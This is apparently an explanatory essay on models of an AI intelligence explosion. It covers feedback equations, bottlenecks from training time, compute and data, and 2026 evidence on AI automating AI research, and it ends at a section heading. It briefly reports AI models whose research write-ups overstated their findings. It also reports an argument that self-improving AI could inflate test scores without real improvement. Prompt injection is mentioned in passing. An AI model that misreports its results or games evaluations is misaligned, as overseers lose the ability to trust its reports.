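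The timetable is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. At Ho and Whitfill's rate of threefold improvement a year, the first doubling would take about 7.6 months, which would stretch the 17 months to 29. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from the present pace, so they leave out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones.

By the 17th month the equation is close to breaking down. If each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into less than 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone working in this field believes this literally. The equation could describe the first few doublings well but not the ninth, when software quality would double in about two weeks. A leading developer now needs far longer than that for one large training run.

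If r is below 1, the software loop fades instead of running away, but AI progress would still not be slow by ordinary standards. A 500-fold gain in efficiency without additional hardware would be enormous, even if it took nine years rather than 17 months.

### When AI does only part of the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI gradually took over part of the work at one company. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote code themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they used chatbots to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. Coding agents then began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time.

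Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do the tasks that fill 80 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times faster, they take 8 days. People's tasks still take 20 days, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold.

The last tasks to be automated bring most of the gain. If AI does every task ten times faster, automating the first 80 percent of the work makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and automating the remaining 20 percent makes it ten times faster. A developer could spend years automating the first 80 percent with only moderate results, then finish quickly if the remaining tasks turned out to be easy for AI. If they turned out to be very hard, the moderate speed-up could last a long time.

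In this arithmetic, no amount of one kind of work can replace any of the other. Research is usually more flexible. An experienced researcher might look at twenty possible experiments and pick the best one. An AI without that judgement could get to the same answer by running small versions of all twenty, if it had enough compute.

Economists describe this flexibility with a number, ρ. When ρ is 1, one kind of work can replace the other completely. When ρ is 0, the inputs are partly replaceable, and growth in one of them can raise output without limit. Below 0, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. If AI does 80 percent of the work and gets m times as much of it done, while human work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

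(0.8 × m^ρ + 0.2)^(1/ρ)

with m^0.8 as the special case when ρ is 0. Setting ρ to −1 reproduces the figures of 3.6 and 5.

| ρ | AI does ten times as much | AI does an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6-fold | 5-fold |
| −0.5 | 4.9-fold | 25-fold |
| −0.2 | 5.8-fold | About 3,100-fold |
| 0 | 6.3-fold | No ceiling |

The values in the middle column differ by less than a factor of two, while those in the last column range from 5 to infinity. We will therefore learn rather little about what far better AI could do by measuring how much today's AI speeds up research, because values of ρ that give similar speedups now imply very different ceilings.

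The ceiling also depends on how much weight the scarce input has. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* treats compute, instead of human work, as the fixed input. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With the same weights but ρ at −0.5, the speedup would be about fourfold.

### Acceleration with people still involved

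An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, so a constant fivefold speed-up isn't enough. Each improvement in AI has to cause more than enough further improvement to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This can happen before AI does all the research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for software progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. Better software directly affects the rate of further software progress by making the next ideas easier or harder to find. It also has an indirect effect, because it makes AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of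 the elasticities along that path. Progress accelerates if the direct and indirect effects add up to more than 1.

For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 percent gain in software efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises research output by 1.2 percent. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, the total is 0.9, and progress slows down. If better research tools raised the gain in research output from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, the indirect effect would be 0.8, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate. People could still be doing a good share of the work in both cases.

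The growth equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the research AI must do for the growth rate to rise. If AI does a fraction s of the research and ρ is 0, effective labour rises with A^s instead of A, and the growth rate rises only if s is greater than 1/r. In the 17-month example, where r is 1.39, AI would have to do 72 percent of the research. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the required share ranges from about 53 percent when r is 1.9 to 83 percent when r is 1.2. If r is below 1, no share is large enough.

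When ρ is below 0, crossing that line isn't enough, because human work becomes a tighter bottleneck as AI labour grows. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work at first and r is 1.39. With ρ at −1, the loop stops accelerating once AI's output of research work has risen by 55 percent. With ρ at −0.2, it keeps accelerating until that output has risen almost ninefold. Past either point, acceleration continues only if AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. Whether partial automation leads to an explosion therefore depends partly on whether those tasks are automated fast enough to offset the tightening bottleneck.

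Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reaches a similar result by a different method in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). Burtsev defines a reproduction number, much like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy, as the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one round of development to the next, and this threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

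Burtsev's measure of feedback includes how much of the AI's potential contribution gets into the next system. Feedback could therefore be strong in a laboratory that relies heavily on people, if they quickly check and adopt the AI's good ideas, and weak in a fully autonomous system whose results mostly fail their tests. In the simplest version of the model, more money or compute speeds up progress without changing whether that progress accelerates itself, so fast progress alone doesn't show that an explosion has begun. The loop can also cross the threshold and later fall below it as the remaining improvements become harder.

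Two of the economists behind the elasticity condition work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a short note about the paper, METR (2026) lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of compute or data and AI that is good at improving algorithms but not at other parts of AI development. METR does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues place the current feedback below the threshold, though it appears to be getting stronger.

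Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish broad ability from the narrow skills that help with AI research. An AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient without improving much at medicine, law or running a business. The research loop might then accelerate for some time with little effect on the economy. That would be rather different from the intelligence explosion Good described, at least until the narrow skills led to a generally more capable system.

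### Davidson's model of 2023

In January 2023, Davidson published one of the first detailed models of these feedback loops. He used it to estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do all of them. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the compute used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. GPT-4 was at roughly 10^24 operations, and Davidson assumed human-level AI would need about 10^35.

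The modeled length of the intermediate period depends largely on the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs and AI that can do all of them. Davidson put this gap at between one and nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), most likely around four, but he had little direct evidence. The brains of less and more able people differ by less than one order of magnitude in size and number of neurons, which suggests a narrow gap. However, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were two orders of magnitude apart, and the gap from 20 percent of jobs to all of them seems larger than that. At one order of magnitude a year, about the pace the model predicts before AI speeds things up much, a gap of four would take four years to cross and a gap of nine would take nine. Feedback shortens those times, but a wide gap still implies a much longer period of merely good AI.

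The model has two main feedback loops. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI does part of the research on software and chips. Davidson set ρ to −0.5, the value he thought best matched similar cases in economics, so tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest without stopping it. He then ran many simulations, drawing values for sixteen main parameters and about fifty others from ranges he considered plausible.

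One of his rough calculations shows why he expected software to improve so quickly at the end. In his example, 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. He assumed the work would become a hundred times harder by the time AI matched people, so a doubling would need 4 million researcher-years. But training such an AI would take so much compute that a tenth of the same hardware could afterwards run 100 million copies. If the copies could work in parallel, they would finish the doubling within about a month.

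Astral Codex Ten tried different parameter values and found that most changed the date of the intelligence explosion but did not prevent it. Preventing it took severe limits on parallel work, severe bottlenecks, or conservative values for all the parameters at once. This is reassuring about the individual guesses but less so about the model's structure, because every run assumes that more effective compute reliably produces more capable AI.

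Davidson's dates now look too late. He expected investors to recognise AI's potential around 2034, and his typical scenario had human-level AI in 2043. Within months of publication, Astral Codex Ten said the first date already looked too late. By 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI companies were spending a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Chan and colleagues also took seriously the possibility that AI research would be fully automated within a few years. The investment loop started about a decade earlier than Davidson expected, but this doesn't refute the three-year interval, which is a separate estimate.

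### Adding the rest of the economy

Davidson and three economists have since replaced the simulation with a more general theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper models an economy with several kinds of research, each of which can make the others more productive. Better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Automation also creates an economic loop, since higher output pays for more computers and more research. Growth becomes explosive, in the economists' strict sense, if the research and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

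The condition depends on how much of national income goes to workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each kind of research, and how many tasks AI has taken over. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary of the economists' results, reports that if AI automated the same share of tasks everywhere, 13 percent would be enough. Automating a task in chip research would do about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary goods production, because diminishing returns in chip research have historically been much milder.

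Thirteen percent is far below the 72 percent from the software equation, mainly because many more feedback loops are at work. An economy already reinvests part of its output in machines. When machines can do some of people's work, including research, that reinvestment adds workers as well as equipment. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* also suggests that the hardware loops are stronger than the software loop. It gives software about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip technology about 65 percent and chip production about 80 percent.

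The effect of automation grows steeply near the threshold for explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double long-run growth, and automating another 5 percentage points would make it explosive. A simple sum shows why feedback loops behave this way. If every gain leads to a further gain half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or twice the first gain. If each further gain is 90 percent as large as the last, the total is ten times the first, and if each is just as large as the last, the total has no limit.

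In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where output in the model becomes infinite. Most of the economy would not need to be automated first, so hospitals, factories and schools could still be using merely good AI when AI research takes off.

Both the 13 percent and the six years assume ρ = 0, which rules out bottlenecks where a scarce human task limits output. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and accept that, with them, a growing population of AI workers would add less and less. They also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. The theory doesn't settle how fast AI will take over new tasks, which is an empirical question. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

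A small group of people produces these models. Davidson and his co-author Anton Korinek also helped write the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Basil Halperin and Parker Whitfill helped write the elasticity paper. The models also share Jones's equation or something close to it. Their agreement that an explosion is possible is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same conclusion with unrelated methods.

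### What intermediate AI contributes

Intermediate AI's most obvious contribution is to research. It writes code, runs experiments and reads papers, so the next system arrives sooner. If it makes research twice as fast for three years, people working alone would need six years to get equally far. Intermediate AI would be indispensable only if no number of human researchers could do some necessary piece of the research. That may be the case, but nobody has identified such a piece.

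Intermediate AI also helps pay for the hardware that trains the next system, because customers buy it and investors see what it can do. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. It is hard to imagine investors paying for that growth if AI had remained useless. A government could pay instead, as the United States did for the first atomic bomb, without income from earlier, weaker ones. But scientists had to persuade the government that the bomb would work, and a useful but limited AI is probably the most persuasive evidence that a better one is possible. Intermediate AI is therefore very important for funding in practice, especially for private companies, but not strictly necessary.

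The case that earlier AI is necessary is strongest for training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around the shortage by letting a model attempt many problems and training it on its successful attempts. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) listed generating training data among the jobs AI was already doing for its developers. Ho and Whitfill add that AI can filter and check data and help build new training problems.

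People could write some of this material, but not in the same quantities, and they may struggle to demonstrate skills they lack. A model that learns from its own successes also needs to be fairly good before this method can make it very good, because a model that fails every problem has nothing to learn from. Training stronger AI in these ways therefore depends on having weaker AI first.

But the weaker AI may not have to exist for long. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It had to play mediocre chess before it could play at a superhuman level, but the mediocre stage lasted only hours. Chess has fixed rules and gives a clear result after every game. AI research has some of the same advantages, since a program can often test whether a change made training faster, but many experiments take far longer than a game of chess.

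## What limits the speed of the loop: training time, compute and data

An improvement in AI speeds up further research only after someone has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. The growth equation leaves out these delays, which is how it can fit infinitely many doublings of software quality into 19 months.

### The length of one turn

Ord adds the delays back by modelling AI improvement in steps, with each turn of the loop lasting one generation time. Suppose AI starts at a quality of 1 and each turn adds the square of its current quality. Its quality rises to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each turn takes three months, this takes 15 months. The growth is much faster than exponential, but quality is still finite after every turn, and only a limited number of turns fit into a given period. Under the continuous version of the same rule, quality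 reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth never reaches infinity in finite time, however large the gains. It can do so only if the turns shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Turns of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, don't shrink fast enough, because their sum eventually exceeds any number. If the first turn takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years, and even a small fixed improvement each turn would be enough.

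Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. Then AI takes over the research, and each doubling makes the AI researchers think twice as fast. The first doubling under AI takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. But the eleventh would have to take about 17 hours, and no factory could produce a new generation of chips that quickly. If each doubling took at least three months, the doublings would get faster for three years and nine months, and after that speed would grow sixteenfold a year.

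Ord thinks a real explosion could well have a similar shape. At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a far higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as the AI runs out of room to improve. This could happen well short of the limits of intelligence, because the type of chip, the learning method or the training data might limit progress first. This pattern would not make the process safe, since, as Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

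(Ord's r is not the r of the previous section. Ord uses the letter for the exponent 1+λ−β, not for the ratio λ/β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, the exponent is 1.28 and the ratio is 1.39. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so they agree on whether progress accelerates, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

### Retraining

Training new models causes most of the unavoidable delay in the software loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing it, because developers can use better software to shorten training. If an equally capable model needs half as much compute, the same hardware can train it in half the time.

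An efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make a model more capable. On Forethought's central assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The need to retrain models raises that to six, because the extra doubling goes into shorter training runs, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

That estimate assumes developers have already been cutting training times as AI gradually took over their research. Forethought also modelled a sudden switch to full automation, when software research is already about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software quality in the model goes to infinity, which is only a marker for the end of the explosion.

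| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. The bottom row is an extreme case, which also starts with faster software progress than the others. In the other rows, the need to retrain makes an explosion lasting weeks very unlikely, but one lasting about a year is still quite possible. Because retraining slows the explosion, a long period of intermediate AI beforehand would shorten it by giving developers time to get used to shorter training runs.

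Developers could avoid some retraining by fine-tuning a finished model, which takes only a little extra training, or by giving it better tools or instructions, which takes none. Forethought thinks that large enough gains of this kind could make a takeoff very fast. Ord is more doubtful, because an AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds but will probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. There is little evidence on how short a leading training run could become, because developers have normally used efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to finish sooner.

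### Compute for experiments

Developing better AI also takes hardware for research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute: running AI researchers, running their experiments and training the next model. A shortage of compute for any of these could weaken the loop, but most of the debate has been about experiments. Millions of AI researchers could probably think of new ideas much faster than existing data centres could test them.

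In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute use and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests one can readily replace the other.

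The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. When σ is above 1, a growing AI workforce can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of hardware. When σ is below 1, the hardware caps how much the workforce can speed up research, just as it does when ρ is below 0. Progress could then keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

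They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted total compute, σ was 2.58, so a software explosion could go ahead without more hardware. When they instead assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, because such experiments get more expensive as models grow. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would not help unless the company could also run more large experiments.

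Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant throughout the data, even though that number is one of the two inputs the second calculation compares. They acknowledge that the result "could be badly wrong". The higher estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 reverses the conclusion.

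Researchers can partly get around a shortage of compute by making each experiment use less of it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* notes that when AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This helps only if experiments much smaller than the largest training runs are informative, and the past decade offers decent evidence that they are. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments at that scale, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed as a result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers also grew quickly and may have made up for the loss.

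Better researchers could also get more out of their experiments by choosing them well and stopping failing ones early. The essay cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, but eight guesses are weak evidence. Studies of labour and capital in other industries may exaggerate how much of a bottleneck compute would be, because they mostly measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become much cleverer. The essay gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

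A harder problem is that some software gains depend on ever larger training runs, which a fixed stock of hardware can't supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.6 to 0.95. All of these are below the threshold, so the software loop would fade. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to measure directly how much they can achieve with less.

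### Data and experience of the real world

A shortage of data could prolong the period of intermediate AI by delaying when AI can do all of AI research. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. Forethought thinks the delay could be significant if skills AI learns on one task continue to transfer poorly to others. Developers might then have to record researchers' screens, or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

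Building those environments takes scarce expertise. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, makes them for leading developers. In the Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he describes training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. This work needs specialists in such attacks, and there are only so many to hire. McIntyre warns that rushing it produces "slop".

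Once AI matches human researchers, suitable training data becomes scarcer. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people have written about it. A technique that an AI invented last week has no such literature, so AI could be worse at using its own discoveries than at using methods developed by people. Developers also improve their training data by collecting the work of human experts, but that work is of little use for training an AI that is already better than the experts.

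AI could fill both gaps by generating its own training data. It could write the missing tutorials and programs, or spend a long time on a hard problem and train its successor on the answer. Reinforcement learning already produces some data better than human examples, which is evidence that this works, at least where a computer can check the answers. But synthetic data is often less effective for training than human work, and producing it takes compute. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software explosion.

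Forethought also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. If every doubling in Chan and colleagues' 17-month timetable took 50 percent longer, the full timetable would take about 26 months, and each doubling would still be shorter than the last. This assumes that the slowdown factor stays constant. If it grew by a third with each doubling, the doublings would stop getting shorter. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closer to the truth.

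*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the more radical objection that, for most jobs, the necessary data doesn't exist and won't exist until AI does those jobs in the real world, so better learning methods can't help. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre might keep raising its test scores without getting better at the work the tests are meant to measure. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that an automatic grader accepts. Simulations have the same weakness, and they can't supply the reactions of customers or voters who haven't yet reacted.

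Gathering such data could take years. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera and explained the job aloud, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to use them would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Forethought is much more optimistic, and expects AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience of every job, which could be enough for a learning method as efficient as a person's.

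There is some evidence for each view. Learning methods do transfer well between fields. For example, researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. But self-driving cars have taken decades, even though their developers used some of the methods that mastered chess in hours, because a car can't safely learn by crashing a million times. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage.

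Reed's objection is stronger against the idea that AI will quickly master every job than against an explosion in AI research itself. A developer's AI can test research ideas in the developer's own lab and see whether the resulting model is better, but it has no such access to a hospital or a battlefield. AI could therefore become extremely good at AI research while remaining merely good at much else.

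### Research that has to happen in sequence

Even with enough compute and data, a million researchers might not do a million times as much useful work as one, because they may duplicate some of each other's effort. The growth equation accounts for this with the parameter λ. At a λ of 0.7, a workforce a million times as large would still make progress about 16,000 times as fast.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell's model therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. The limit rises as researchers find better ways to divide up their work and combine the results.

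What happens next depends on how fast it rises. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual predictions hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises more slowly than the technology improves, automation may speed up progress without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

AI should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies don't need years of training because they start with the same knowledge as existing ones, and they can share code and results. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI systems work together on one project, as an example of how to use more compute at once. Switching to AI researchers could greatly raise the limit on how much work can usefully be done in parallel, but perhaps only once. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same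 blind spots, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied.

Each stage of a training run depends on the results of the stage before, so better coordination can't speed up the sequence. Extra hardware can run more experiments in parallel but can't always finish any one of them sooner. Shortening a single experiment may require faster chips, which a software explosion by definition doesn't have time to wait for. Running smaller experiments partly avoids this limit.

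Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The test would have to separate the effects of duplicated work from those of the problem getting harder.

### Software, chip design and chip production

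If software can't sustain an explosion on its own, hardware might, but over a longer period. Forethought compares the loops by their delays and by how far each could raise effective compute before approaching physical limits. The estimates of how far each could go are very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Work AI must take over | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model; less for fine-tuning | Research at AI companies | About a trillionfold |
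| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and produce a stock of new chips | Research at chip designers, manufacturers and their suppliers | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Mining, construction and factory work, with robots | About 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth |

AI will probably automate software research first, since all of it happens on computers and AI companies can observe their own staff. Chip research also involves a lot of computer work, but much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices outside the AI companies, and testing a design means building it. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

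Adding the slower hardware loops makes lasting acceleration more likely. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Forethought puts the chance at 50 percent for software alone, about 75 percent for software and chip design together, and about 90 percent for all three loops. But if software progress faded early, the world might have years of useful but limited AI while it waited for chips and factories.

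Developers could shorten the wait by starting with chip designs that existing factories can make, and AI might find faster ways to build new factories. Both proposals are reasonable, but there is little evidence yet of how much time they would save. Some hardware improvements are especially slow. For example, Ord says that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on advanced chips, could take decades.

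### Minimum times and slower progress

A limit sets a minimum duration for an intelligence explosion only if some step takes a certain amount of time however much labour is available. Training runs, experiments that must run in order and factory construction are all like this, though better technology can shorten each of them. The explosion then takes at least as long as the shortest possible turn of the loop multiplied by the number of turns needed. If software had to go through six generations and each took at least a month, the explosion would last at least six months. The number of turns is as uncertain as their length, because a very capable AI might fit several doublings of efficiency into one generation.

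Shortages of compute and data, and the difficulty of coordinating researchers, reduce what each turn of the loop achieves rather than setting a minimum time for it. The size of the reduction depends on how well AI can work around them. It could be small, as Forethought expects for data, or large enough to stop acceleration, as it would be if limited compute halved the returns to research. The need for real-world feedback can have either effect. More recordings of people at work would help AI learn a job sooner, but a trial of whether a drug extends human life has to wait for the patients to age.

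The most defensible minimum times are therefore too short to guarantee a long period of merely good AI. Training would probably stretch a software explosion to most of a year or longer. That is much longer than the hours or days some early writers imagined, but it would still give governments very little time to respond. The period would last many years only if compute or data severely limited progress, or if software gains faded and further progress depended on better hardware. The evidence for each of these is still weak.

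## How much AI research AI does now, and whether progress is accelerating

AI now does a large share of AI research but not all of it, so the world is in the period of intermediate AI. If that period begins when AI saves researchers a noticeable amount of time, it began less than two years ago. Early in 2025, AI wrote only a few percent of the code at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and it wasn't clear that AI saved programmers any time. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 20 percent longer to finish tasks when they used the AI tools of February to June 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but later judged its data too unreliable to show how much the tools help.

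### What developers report about their own work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The share passed 90 percent in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing.

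The share of code that AI writes shows how much of the typing it has taken over, but typing is only part of research. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and its research surely didn't become five times as productive from one quarter to the next. Kwa (2026), at METR, estimated the gain implied by an eightfold rise, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. Under every standard economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone made a researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality has some support, since many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code had roughly caught up with human code by mid-2026, but AI may well use more lines to do the same job.

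In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about their productivity. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

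Taken literally, "four times as productive" is also a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that it would mean AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The essay describes this as very unlikely. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, from spring 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

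Anthropic has also had its own models estimate how much of its research AI leads. Chan and colleagues report that, by these ratings, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. This is a much better measure of AI's contribution to research than lines of code. But models may rate other models' work too generously, and the 26 percent could be mostly easier work. Since most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, research may not necessarily speed up as steeply as this share rises.

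Compute use is harder to inflate than a survey answer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). AI companies are short of compute, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have done this unless it found the AI's work valuable. But it didn't give the starting share, so the current share may still be small.

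### How AI does on research tasks

AI's results on research tests vary widely by task. In one test, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

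Claude has also done well on the less tightly defined problem of getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Methods were scored by the share of a performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents designed and ran their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

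*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested two models on a harder task, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show they could have invented it.

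In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

The 97 percent and 15 percent results are consistent because the two tests compared AI with different human work. In Anthropic's test, the agents had to beat one week of work by two people, while in Epoch AI's test, AI had to match a method that had succeeded, presumably after many other people's ideas had failed. AI can therefore do better than a typical week of human research and still fall well short of the best ideas in the field.

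Neither Epoch AI nor Kirgis and colleagues tested enough problems to show how often AI fails. They also tested AI working alone, while developers pair it with people who can supply the idea or notice a bad result. Poor scores on these tests are evidence against full automation in autumn 2026, but AI could still be speeding up human researchers a great deal.

The missing skill seems to be judgement about what to try, and some evidence suggests it is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April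 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, which can't show that a model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers because the company picked moments when they had chosen badly.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

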